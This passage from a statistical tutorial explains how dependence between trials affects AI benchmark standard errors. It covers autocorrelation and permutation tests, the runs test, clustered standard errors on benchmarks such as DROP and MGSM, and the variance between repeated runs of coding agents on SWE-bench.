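| 30 | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The usual approximation rejected 5.8% of series of length 20 for negative dependence. When the Ljung-Box variance replaced $1/n$ but the mean stayed at zero, the test was still asymmetric at that length, rejecting 2.6% of series for positive dependence and 7.7% for negative. Correcting the asymmetry also requires including the shift in the mean.

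This asymmetry is a problem for evaluators because positive dependence makes the usual standard error too small, and the usual limits are least sensitive to it. Ayadi and Mélard (2004), in *On the Distribution of the Sample Autocorrelations of a White Noise Process*, reached the same conclusion by computing the exact distribution of $r_k$ for normal data. For positive autocorrelation, $1.96/\sqrt n$ was the worst approximation they compared, and Dufour and Roy's moments were generally the best. In a series of 18 yearly changes in company income, the exact test found significant autocorrelation at lag 1 and the usual limits did not.

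Those calculations assume normal scores, but the possible orders of a short pass-or-fail series are few enough to count. A series of 20 trials with 10 passes has 184,756 possible orders, all equally likely under independence. The constant band, ±0.438, flags positive dependence in 1.9% of them and negative dependence in 5.1%, although a 5% test should flag 2.5% on each side. With the exact mean (−0.05) and standard deviation (0.218), the limits become −0.477 and 0.377, and each side flags 1.9%. The rate cannot get closer to 2.5% because $r_1$ moves in steps of 0.1.

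### Shuffling the results

A permutation test avoids these approximations. The evaluator computes $r_1$, shuffles the results into a random order and computes it again, repeating the shuffle several thousand times. The share of shuffles with an $r_1$ at least as large as the original is the p-value. If the results are exchangeable, the original order is just one more shuffle, so the test has the right false-alarm rate at any length and any pass rate. (Ties between equal values of $r_1$ can make it slightly conservative.)

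Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, prove that for pass-or-fail results, any test whose false-alarm rate is exactly 5% whatever the pass rate must be a permutation test. Romano and Tirlea simulated 10,000 series of 10 independent, normally distributed results each. The permutation test rejected independence in 5.0% of the series, while the Box-Pierce test, which at a single lag is equivalent to the constant band, rejected it in 2.0%.

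The Wald-Wolfowitz runs test, from 1940, is an older test in the same family and needs no computer. In its name, a "run" means an unbroken stretch of equal results, not a pass through an evaluation. Too few stretches suggest that equal results cluster, and too many suggest that they alternate. With $a$ passes and $b$ fails in random order, the number of stretches $R$ has mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{2ab}{n},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(R)=\frac{2ab\,(2ab-n)}{n^2(n-1)} .$$

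*Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (2020) uses the test on binary sequences and cites work from 1947 showing that the test has reasonable power when each result depends on the one before.

The 20-trial series has 10 passes, 10 fails and 6 stretches, where 11 would be expected, with a standard deviation of 2.18. The exact probability comes from counting. Ten passes can split into three stretches in 36 ways, and so can ten fails. Either kind can come first, so $2\times36\times36=2{,}592$ orders have exactly 6 stretches. Another 830 have fewer. The one-sided p-value is therefore

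$$\frac{3{,}422}{184{,}756}=1.9\%,$$

and doubling it gives a two-sided value of 3.7%. When exactly half the trials pass, $r_1$ depends only on $R$, so a permutation test of $r_1$ that used every order would give the same answer.

Some evaluators may prefer a more intuitive measure, such as the pass rate after three passes in a row minus the pass rate after three fails in a row, but this measure is also biased in short series. In Ritzwoller and Romano's simulations of 100 independent trials with a true pass rate of 50%, the difference averaged −8 percentage points instead of zero, and a nominal 5% test that ignored this bias rejected independence only 2% of the time. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo had discovered the bias in research on the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again. A 1985 experiment by Gilovich and colleagues had found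 no such effect, but its tests did not correct for the bias. Shuffling corrects for it because the shuffled series have the same bias.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of series tested. If ten independent series are each tested at the 5% level, at least one will look dependent about 40% of the time. Ritzwoller and Romano tested 26 basketball shooters and corrected for the number of tests. Only one shooter's results were consistently incompatible with independence. He made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 of 18. An evaluator who tests 26 models or tasks separately faces the same risk of false alarms.

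To test for any dependence across several series, an evaluator can pool the evidence in a joint test, averaging the statistic over all the series and shuffling results only within each one. If each series contains repeated trials on one item, this keeps an easy item's passes with that item. Shuffling results across items would confuse differences in difficulty with dependence over time.

A small p-value shows that the order of the results matters, but it does not prove that $\rho_1$ differs from zero. Romano and Tirlea simulated products of neighbouring random draws, which are dependent but uncorrelated, so the usual standard error is right for them. The ordinary permutation test rejected the null hypothesis in 17.5% of series with 1,000 results. Dividing $r_1$ by its estimated standard deviation, in the original series and in every shuffle, reduced that to 5.3%.

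### Pass rates near 0% or 100%

In a long series, the constant band does not depend on the pass rate, but a series needs more trials to count as long when fails are rare. Suppose a system passes 97 of 100 trials. A fail then deviates from the average by −0.97 and a pass by only 0.03, so $r_1$ depends almost entirely on whether any two fails are adjacent. If no two are, $r_1$ is about −0.03. If two are, it is about 0.31, which is outside the limits of ±0.196. Because $r_1$ can take almost no values between these, a normal distribution describes it badly.

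Counting the possible orders gives the false-alarm rate of the constant band at lag 1:

| Fails in 100 trials | What puts $r_1$ outside the band | $r_1$ in that case (about) | Share of random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the two fails are neighbours | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| 3 | one neighbouring pair | 0.31 | 5.9% |
| 4 | one neighbouring pair | 0.22 | 11.6% |
| 5 | two neighbouring pairs | 0.37 | 1.2% |

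One extra fail can cut the false-alarm rate from 11.6% to 1.2%, so the actual rate can be far from the nominal 5%. All these false alarms are for positive dependence, because $r_1$ cannot come close to the lower cutoff of −0.196 with so few fails.

The last column also contains exact p-values. When two of four fails are adjacent, the p-value is 11.6%, which is weak evidence of dependence even though the bar on the plot crosses the significance line. A permutation test would give the same p-value, and it cannot add information that the series lacks. With a single fail, $r_1$ is about −0.01 wherever the fail occurs, and with no fails it is undefined.

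The number of neighbouring pairs of fails expected under independence gives a quick check on whether the normal approximation is safe. It is about $nq^2$, where $n$ is the number of trials and $q$ is the fail rate. At a 95% pass rate, 500 trials give 1.25 expected pairs, and it takes 2,000 trials to reach 5. At low pass rates, the same calculation applies to passes.

### How much dependence a test can find

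Even a test with a perfect false-alarm rate can miss dependence that matters. Suppose the true autocorrelation at lag 1 is $\rho$. In a long series, $r_1$ is then roughly normal around $\rho$ with a standard deviation near $1/\sqrt n$, as long as $\rho$ is small. A two-sided 5% test catches the dependence 80% of the time if

$$\rho=\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{2.8}{\sqrt n},$$

where 1.96 is the distance to the limit and 0.84 is the extra margin that puts 80% of the estimates beyond it.

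Ritzwoller and Romano's results support this formula for pass-or-fail series. In their model, the system passes with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ after a pass and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ after a fail, which makes the lag-1 autocorrelation $2\varepsilon$. They derive the power of the one-sided permutation test, for which the formula's 2.8 becomes 2.5. They also show that in long series this test is equivalent to the most powerful unbiased test against dependence on the previous result, so a different statistic would add little power.

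The table shows the smallest correlation that the two-sided test detects with 80% power, and how a correlation of that size affects the standard error if the correlation decays geometrically. The row for 164 results matches the number of items in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

| Results | Smallest $\rho$ found with 80% power | True standard error ÷ usual one | Share of "95%" intervals that contain the true value |
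|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 73% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 1.52 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 1.33 | 86% |
| 164 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 88% |
| 500 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 93% |

The test usually detects any geometrically decaying correlation large enough to matter when there are 1,000 results. With 30 results, it can miss a correlation one time in five even when the true standard error is 76% larger than the usual formula gives, and it misses smaller correlations more often. Finding no correlation in 30 trials is therefore a poor reason to trust the usual formula.

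The rows for short series also somewhat overstate power if the evaluator uses the constant band, because the correlation estimates are too low on average. For 50 results, a correlation of 0.25 and a test at the 10% level, the same approximation gives 55% power, compared with 43% in Hassler and colleagues' simulations.

Dependence that begins only after a streak is harder to detect. If the pass probability changes only after three equal results in a row, Ritzwoller and Romano's formulas imply that the change must be four times as large for the lag-1 test to have the same power. Comparing pass rates after streaks of three requires a change only twice as large, but the evaluator would have to know beforehand which streak length to use.

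Pooling several series gives the tests more power. If all the series have the same dependence, pooling 50 items with 20 trials each gives about as much power as one series of 1,000 trials. If only half of the series are dependent, the correlation in those has to be twice as strong to give the same power.

### A drift that the plot misses

The power table assumes that correlation fades quickly. Very weak correlation that lasts for hundreds of trials can distort the standard error more and is much harder to see on a plot.

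Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts at one task, 250 on each of four days. Its pass rate varies from day to day around 50%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Attempts within a day are independent given that day's rate. Over repetitions of the whole exercise, two attempts on the same day have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.07^2}{0.25}=0.0196,$$

and attempts on different days have none. Each attempt shares its day with 249 others, so the design effect is $1+249\times0.0196=5.9$. The usual standard error is 1.58 percentage points. The true one is 2.4 times as large, at 3.83 points.

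The constant band for 1,000 results is ±0.062, while the autocorrelation at short lags is about 0.02. The estimates on the plot are typically lower, around 0.015, because they measure deviations from the average of these particular four days. The bar at lag 1 will fall outside the band less than one time in ten, hardly more often than if the results were independent. The average of the first 20 bars is more informative because they all tend to be positive, but even that average is only about two standard errors above zero.

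Comparing the daily averages works much better. Suppose the four days have 133, 105, 145 and 117 passes, which are pass rates of 53.2%, 42.0%, 58.0% and 46.8%. With $m$ trials in each block, $\hat p_b$ for the pass rate in block $b$ and $\hat p$ for the overall rate, the statistic is

$$X^2=\sum_{b}\frac{m\,(\hat p_b-\hat p)^2}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)} .$$

If trials are independent and the pass rate is the same on all four days, the statistic for comparing daily pass rates approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Here the statistic is 14.8, above the 5% critical value of 7.8, and the p-value is 0.2%. If daily pass rates come from a normal distribution with this much variation, the test will detect the variation about 70% of the time. The test is more sensitive than any single bar in the autocorrelation plot because each daily average uses all the pairs of trials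 within that day.

The test works best when the block boundaries match the points where conditions changed, so an evaluator who knows when the days, software versions or server sessions began should use those boundaries. Choosing blocks after looking at the results would produce false alarms, and a block that spans a change averages part of it away. The tasks must also be comparable across blocks, so a benchmark file sorted by difficulty needs to be shuffled first.

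Day-to-day variation matters only if the score is meant to describe more than those four days. The usual standard error of 1.58 points is about right for the system's average over those days alone. The standard error for its long-run average can be estimated directly by dividing the standard deviation of the four daily rates by $\sqrt4$, which gives 3.5 points. Because that estimate rests on just four numbers, a 95% interval should extend 3.18 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. The interval then runs from about 39% to 61%, compared with 47% to 53% under the usual formula.

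## What benchmark data show about related questions and their order

In the four-day example, attempts from the same day resembled one another, and the usual standard error was less than half the true one. Benchmark items can form similar groups, called clusters, when they share a reading passage, a template or a maths problem. Measurements published since 2024 show that clusters can triple the standard error of a benchmark score or barely change it.

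### The clustered standard error

In November 2024, Miller brought a remedy from the social sciences to language-model evaluations. Write $x_{i,c}$ for the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$. The clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(x_{i,c}-\bar x)(x_{j,c}-\bar x)} .$$

The first term is the square of the usual standard error. The second is a sum over every item paired with every other item in its cluster, where each pair contributes the product of the two scores' deviations from the overall average. A product is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the average, so clusters that the system mostly passes or mostly fails increase the total. Dividing by $n^2$ turns the total into a variance of the average, as in the double sum of covariances.

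The formula omits pairs of questions from different clusters because it treats clusters as independent draws. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable because the deviations sum to zero, so the squared deviations plus the products for all pairs in the benchmark would also total exactly zero.

If every cluster has the same number of items, the formula gives almost the same result as averaging the scores within each cluster and applying $s/\sqrt n$ to the cluster averages. If the scores within a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation. If they are uncorrelated, the second term is close to zero and the formula gives nearly the usual standard error.

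Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM poses each maths problem in ten languages. The table's last two columns are calculated from Miller's figures. The intraclass correlation, $r$, is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. For clusters of $m$ items, the design effect is $1+(m-1)r$ (derived below).

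| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Usual standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Implied $r$ | Share of usual "95%" intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 48% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 93% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 70% |

DROP's 9,622 items are worth about 1,030 independent ones, fewer than the 2,890 or so from the much smaller RACE-H. Both cluster size and correlation contribute to the difference. DROP has about 16 items per passage and RACE-H about three. With RACE-H's correlation, DROP's ratio would be 1.5, and with DROP's correlation, RACE-H's ratio would also be 1.5. (The implied $r$ for DROP is probably somewhat too high, because the calculation assumes passages with equal numbers of questions.)

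Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of items. Miller also concludes that Meta's confidence intervals for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension benchmarks were probably too narrow. Miller gives only one ratio per benchmark, so the figures do not show how much the ratio varies between models.

### Items made from templates and rewrites

Some newer benchmarks contain clusters of related questions because their makers wrote a small set of originals and generated variations of each. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *EU-Agent-Bench*, tested whether AI agents break European Union law while carrying out harmless-looking requests. They wrote 60 requests by hand, then had a language model produce nine variations of each, changing only names, numbers and minor wording. They ran each of the resulting 600 requests ten times.

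For six of the seven models, the clustered interval was 2.5 to 3.0 times as wide as the usual one. The two intervals printed for Gemini 2.5 Flash are identical, probably because of a misprint, since both are as wide as the other models' clustered intervals. With ten versions of each original, the ratio could hardly exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, its value when all ten versions always get the same score. For the six models, the 600 requests therefore gave only as much information as 66 to 98 independent requests would, so the nine rewrites of each original added little to the 60 originals.

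Accounting for clustering changes whether some differences between these models are significant. Qwen3 8B acted legally 52.7% of the time and Kimi K2 45.4%, a difference of 7.3 points. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the difference, which would make it highly significant. The clustered standard error is 5.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two models on each request, might still distinguish them.

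In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 118 expert-written rules to generate 5,180 questions about choosing the right maintenance action, or about 44 questions per rule. Intervals based on rules were 3.2 times as wide as intervals based on questions. In a comparison of the top two models, the p-value rose from 0.15 to 0.51.

De Silva and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.896 and an effective sample of about 130, but those figures are inconsistent with their intervals. A correlation that high would make the intervals more than six times as wide as if answers were independent. The measured ratio of 3.2 implies a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective sample of about 500. The pass rates of individual rules support the lower correlation. Their standard deviation averaged 0.222, whereas independent answers would give about 0.07. The difference between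 the squares, 0.044, is roughly a fifth of the variance of a single pass-or-fail score. The 0.896 figure may be the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, which would be 0.92 if single questions had a correlation of 0.2.

Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, compared humans and language models on illusions about how long events last. Their 6,684 pairs of short scenarios came from 115 templates, an average of 58 per template. They warn that the effective sample is smaller than the raw count, and they cluster their standard errors by template. They give no unclustered figures, but with clusters this large, an intraclass correlation of only 0.05 would give a design effect of 3.9 and nearly double the standard error.

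Items can also belong to two kinds of cluster at once. In an experiment reported in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), language models answered 116 survey questions in the role of up to 2,700 invented people, so each answer shared its question with some answers and its person with others. After the analysis allowed for both kinds of cluster, the large effects, such as those of ideology, remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

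How strongly results depend on each other also varies with the score being analysed. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) tested two scores on SQuAD 2.0, which has 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs. The raw score measured how strongly a model preferred to give no answer, and its intraclass correlation within paragraphs was −0.003. When the score recorded only whether this preference was in the top tenth, the correlation was 0.064. Chance does not explain the second result, since randomly reassigning questions to paragraphs gave values above 0.0074 only 5% of the time. An evaluator who reports a pass rate should therefore measure the correlation between passes and fails, even if a finer score is available.

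*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a platform where people compare two models' answers, and found that users seldom submit the same prompt twice. Clustering standard errors by prompt would therefore change them very little, although votes from the same person could still be related.

The clustered formula does not apply to results that are not averages. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) used a correlation coefficient to measure the faithfulness of models' explanations, with several altered versions of each original example. It used a bootstrap that resampled the original examples, keeping each one together with all its versions, and recomputed the coefficient each time. The spread of these coefficients gave the interval.

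### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error is an estimate, and its reliability depends mainly on the number of clusters. With $C$ clusters of equal size, the formula's variance averages about $(C-1)/C$ of the true variance, so with five clusters it is about 20% too low. With one cluster, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated clustered benchmarks with 3 to 100 items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem.) On the small benchmarks, clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every size. It had an advantage because the simulated data came from the model and prior distribution it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution that produced the data, the Bayesian method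 still generally did no worse than the standard intervals.

A simpler partial remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding quantile of the $t$ distribution with $C-1$ degrees of freedom. Bao and Srikumar made such an adjustment for illusions with few templates. The multiplier is 2.00 for 60 clusters, 2.16 for 14 and 2.78 for five.

### How clusters appear on an autocorrelation plot

Clustering is a form of autocorrelation if the file lists each cluster's items together. Suppose that every cluster has $m$ items, that two results from the same cluster have a correlation of $r$, and that results from different clusters are uncorrelated. A cluster of $m$ items contains $m-k$ pairs that are $k$ places apart. In a long file, the share of lag-$k$ pairs that lie within one cluster is therefore $1-k/m$, and the average correlation at that lag is

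$$\rho_k=r\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)\quad\text{for } k<m,$$

and zero at longer lags. The variance formula for correlated results then gives a design effect of

$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}r\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)=1+2r\left[(m-1)-\frac{m-1}{2}\right]=1+(m-1)r .$$

This calculation uses the sum of the lags from 1 to $m-1$, which is $m(m-1)/2$. It leaves out two small corrections for the length of the file, but they cancel, so the result is exact for any whole number of clusters.

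*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to safety tests whose prompts come in families of paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the actual number of prompts.

The formula also shows a limit to what an evaluator can gain by enlarging clusters. A cluster of $m$ results carries as much information as $m/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/r$. At MGSM's correlation of 0.28, the ten versions of a problem are equivalent to 2.8 independent problems, and translating the problem into a hundred more languages would not raise that number above 3.6.

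The plot shows this dependence only if it includes the right lags. If the MGSM file put the ten versions of each problem side by side, the bars would on average decline in a straight line from 0.25 at lag 1 to 0.03 at lag 9, then stay near zero. The first eight bars would typically fall outside the constant band of ±0.039.

If the file is sorted by language instead, with the problems in the same order within each language, the same nine bars move to lags 250, 500 and so on up to 2,250, but the design effect is still 3.5.

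In a file sorted by language, correlation at short lags could even reflect a different kind of dependence, caused by differences between languages. If the system's pass rate varies between languages with a standard deviation of 10 points around 75%, neighbouring results have a correlation of about 0.05, just outside the band. But each problem appears once in every language, so these differences cancel in the problem averages and do not add to the clustered standard error. An evaluator who relies on the plot has to check the row order before choosing lags. The clustered formula groups results by problem number, so it gives the same answer for any row order.

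### Shuffling and sorting

The autocorrelation plot depends on the order of the results, although the standard error of their average does not. This is a serious objection to using the plot on benchmark items, because rearranging the file can make the dependence between results look stronger or weaker than it is.

Shuffling results hides dependence between related items. If an evaluator shuffles the 2,500 MGSM results, a permutation test at lag 1 will reject independence no more often than its false-alarm rate, but the usual standard error is still 0.86 points and the clustered standard error is still 1.62. Running items in random order is a sensible precaution for detecting drift, but a plot of the results over time then won't show whether related items are dependent.

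Sorting has the opposite effect. Suppose an evaluator draws 500 unrelated items whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then sorts them from easy to hard. Neighbouring items have nearly equal pass probabilities, so the bars start at about 0.33, far outside the limits of ±0.088, and fall by only 0.002 per lag. The usual standard error, here 2.24 points, is still correct for generalized accuracy because the items were drawn independently. An evaluator who adjusted it using the first 20 bars would estimate a design effect of 13.5 and wrongly report a standard error of 8.2 points.

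The objection is therefore right about the standard error, but it does not show that the usual formula is safe. The standard error depends on how items were added to the benchmark, and the file order is useful only when it preserves some information about that process. This happens when the benchmark's developers wrote several questions about one passage before moving to the next, filled in one template many times in a row, or added items in batches from different sources. Alphabetical order, order of difficulty and random order give little or no information about how the items were drawn.

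If the file identifies the passage or template behind each item, the clustered formula uses those labels directly and the autocorrelation plot adds little. The plot is more useful when the labels are missing or when the clusters may themselves be related. For example, SQuAD's 1,204 paragraphs come from only 35 articles. An evaluator could average the scores within each paragraph and plot the autocorrelation of those averages in file order. Strong correlation between neighbouring paragraphs would be a reason to consider clustering by article. The evaluator would still need to know how the file was ordered, because sorting unrelated paragraphs by difficulty could also produce this correlation.

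### Clustering should follow the sampling design

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the decision to cluster depends on how the sample was drawn, so finding correlation within groups is not enough to settle it. (They also consider how treatments are assigned, which does not arise for the average score of one system.) They describe sampling in two stages, first choosing clusters from the population and then units from those clusters. If the first stage includes every cluster, the sample is random and needs no clustering, however similar the units within a cluster are. If it includes only some clusters, the standard error must allow for the ones left out. An earlier version of the paper (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) gives the same reason for clustering.

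They reject the idea that clustering is harmless when unnecessary. In a sample of 2.6 million people from the 2000 US census, they estimated the effect of college on earnings. Clustering by state made the standard error more than twenty times as large, although the sample included every state. Their own method, which allows for this, gave a standard error about three times the unclustered one. (That method compares treated and untreated people within each cluster, so it does not carry over to a plain benchmark average.)

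A benchmark divided into subjects raises the same issue. Suppose it has 12,000 items in 14 subjects, a system gets 80% correct, and its pass rates across subjects have a standard deviation of 10 points. The usual standard error is 0.37 points, while clustering by subject gives 2.7 points. The smaller figure is appropriate if the score is meant to describe performance on those 14 subjects, because repeating the evaluation would mean drawing new items from the same subjects. If the subjects stand for a much wider range of knowledge, repeating it would mean drawing new subjects too, and the larger figure is closer.

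*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured clustering by subject on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 items each. For nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks, it analysed the difference between the two models' scores on each item. Pairing removes much of the correlation, because a hard subject lowers both scores. The median intraclass correlation was 0.001, but because the clusters were so large, the median design effect was 1.88. Two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5, because most of the gap between the models came from a few subjects.

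A design effect of 31.5 makes the standard error 5.6 times as large, so whether one model is significantly better can depend on which subjects the result is meant to cover. By Abadie and colleagues' argument, there is reason to apply the design effect only when asking which model would do better on subjects beyond these 14, though 14 clusters are too few to estimate it well.

The case for clustering is stronger for passages, maths problems and templates. DROP's 588 passages are a tiny fraction of those it could have used, and its users want to know how well a system reads passages in general. The case is less obvious for the 118 rules in *DiagnosticIQ*, because a company that uses exactly those rules could treat them as the whole population. But they cover only 16 types of equipment, and De Silva and colleagues mention a full catalogue of more than 800, so a claim about industrial maintenance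 in general needs the wider intervals.

Abadie and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show whether clustered sampling requires an adjustment. A high intraclass correlation shows that clustering would change the standard errors, but not that it is appropriate. Their argument is harder to apply to benchmarks than to a census, because benchmark authors rarely draw items at random from a list. The evaluator has to imagine the population, and therefore has to state whether a repetition would draw new items, new passages or whole new subjects.

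### Related items and benchmark accuracy

When estimating accuracy on the benchmark itself, the items stay the same in every repetition. A difficult passage lowers the pass probabilities of all its questions by the same amount each time, so its difficulty adds no variance. If the system answers each question in a fresh session, clustering by passage would make the confidence interval too wide.

For Qwen3 8B on *EU-Agent-Bench*, the clustered standard error for generalized accuracy is 4.2 points, while the usual one, based on 600 request averages, is 1.6 points. The usual figure would be right only if the 600 requests were unrelated. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error would be at most 0.65 points with 6,000 independent trials, because the variance of a single pass-or-fail trial cannot exceed 0.25. (The true limit is slightly higher because Lichkovski and colleagues discarded trials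 in which the model did not call the required tool.) The usual figure is therefore too small for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy.

Related items affect benchmark accuracy when their answers share some randomness. If an evaluator puts all the questions about a passage into one prompt, the model can misread something early in its response and get several answers wrong, but it might not make the same mistake on another run. The evaluator should then cluster standard errors by prompt, even though the items are the same in every run.

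## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation

When an evaluator runs the same benchmark on the same AI system several times, the scores usually differ, sometimes by several points. Scores would vary even if the trials within each run were independent, so the variation is evidence of dependence only if it is larger than independent trials would produce.

### The between-run variance test

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the system passes item $i$, and let $x_i$ be its result in one run. Every run uses the same $n$ items, so the variance of a run's score is

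$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{i}p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_k)\right].$$

If the trials are independent given the items, the covariances are zero and only the first sum remains. If trials in a run share something that differs between runs, such as server load, the covariances tend to be positive and the scores vary more from run to run.

Suppose item $i$ passes in $c_i$ of $m$ runs. Then $c_i(m-c_i)/(m(m-1))$ is an unbiased estimate of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and adding these up and dividing by $n^2$ gives the predicted variance. The test statistic is

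$$(m-1)\times\frac{\text{observed variance between runs}}{\text{predicted variance}},$$

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom if the trials are independent. (William Cochran published an equivalent test in 1950.)

With ten runs, the observed standard deviation must exceed the predicted one by 37% to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. On a 500-item benchmark, an average correlation of 0.002 between trials would cause an excess of that size, and that correlation is too weak to see in an autocorrelation plot of a single run. But a test with ten runs would miss a true excess of 37% more than half the time. It has 80% power only if the true excess is at least 77%. Detecting an excess of 20% with the same power takes about 90 runs.

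The weak point is the observed variance, as a simulation in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates. Wang simulated five runs of 100 items that each pass half the time, then estimated the between-run variance from the five run scores and, separately, from the item results. The estimate from the run scores was about 500 times as variable. Wang therefore recommends using the item results, but notes that the two methods agree only if the randomness acts independently on each item. An evaluator who uses the item results without checking this condition would miss any fault that affects a whole run.

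The test also misses some problems. A faulty prompt template creates no excess if it is the same in every run. A cache that returns a stored answer each time an item comes up also creates no excess, because it removes the variation from both sides of the comparison.

### Coding agents on SWE-bench

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems in which an agent must fix a reported bug and pass automated tests. It tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of an agent's attempt at one problem.

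Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and several were 1.5 or more even at temperature 0, where the model should always output the most probable token. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so ranges this wide are expected given these standard deviations.

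To check for dependence, we need the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Bjarnason and colleagues don't report it, but for two configurations they give enough to bound it. They report pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5, the chance that all five succeed. For an item with pass probability $p$, write $g=p(1-p)$. The gap between the two measures is then

$$1-(1-p)^5-p^5=5g(1-g).$$

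Since $g$ is at most 0.25, the average $g$ lies between the gap from pass^5 to pass@5 divided by 5 and the same gap divided by 3.75. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold has a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The gap of 37.4 points puts the average $g$ between 0.075 and 0.100. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a predicted standard deviation of 1.22 to 1.41 points.

An older experiment, in *SWE-agent* (2024), allows an exact prediction. The paper reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent on the 300 items of SWE-bench Lite, with scores from 17.33% to 18.67%. It also reports pass@1 and pass@2, whose difference equals the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$.

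| Configuration | Runs | Predicted standard deviation (points) | Observed | Smallest value that would be a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 10 | 1.22–1.41 | 1.5 | 1.68–1.94 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 10 | 1.04–1.20 | 1.1 | 1.43–1.65 |
| GPT-4, SWE-agent | 6 | 1.41 | 0.54 | 2.10 |

None of the three experiments has significant excess variation. The GPT-4 runs agree more closely than expected, and agreement this close would happen by chance about one time in fifty. The experiments therefore show variation without clear dependence, but they can't rule out moderate dependence. For DeepSWE-preview, the true standard deviation between runs could be as high as 2.5 points.

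The configuration most worth checking is Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, which had the largest standard deviation, 1.8 points, around an average score of 22.3%. If its items varied in difficulty about as much as they did for DeepSWE-preview, the standard deviation would be only 1.1 to 1.2 points with independent trials. The difference would be statistically significant if this were the only configuration tested, but the largest of twelve standard deviations can be expected to look high. The assumption about difficulty is also a guess, which could be replaced by an estimate from the item results.

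The usual standard error would be the wrong comparison because it describes generalized accuracy. It is 2.12 points for DeepSWE-preview, so a real excess over the prediction could fall below that and be missed.

Much of the variation seems to come from small early differences that grow during a run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs usually diverged within the first 1% of a trajectory. In one Django task at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced identical text for 93 tokens. One then began searching for a particular class and ended with a patch in the wrong place, while the other began checking the source code more widely and solved the task. Differences can grow this way within each trial without making the trials dependent on one another.

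### Models set to be deterministic

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. They used hosted services and settings that should have made the answers repeatable, but accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

They also report a gap of up to 70% between the "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. The best possible score counts an item as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible score counts it only if all ten did. The gap is the share of items whose result changed at least once, and no actual run had either score. In the paper's earlier version, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), Mixtral has a best possible score of 75% and a worst possible score of 3%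 on 100 college mathematics questions, so its result changed on 72 of them.

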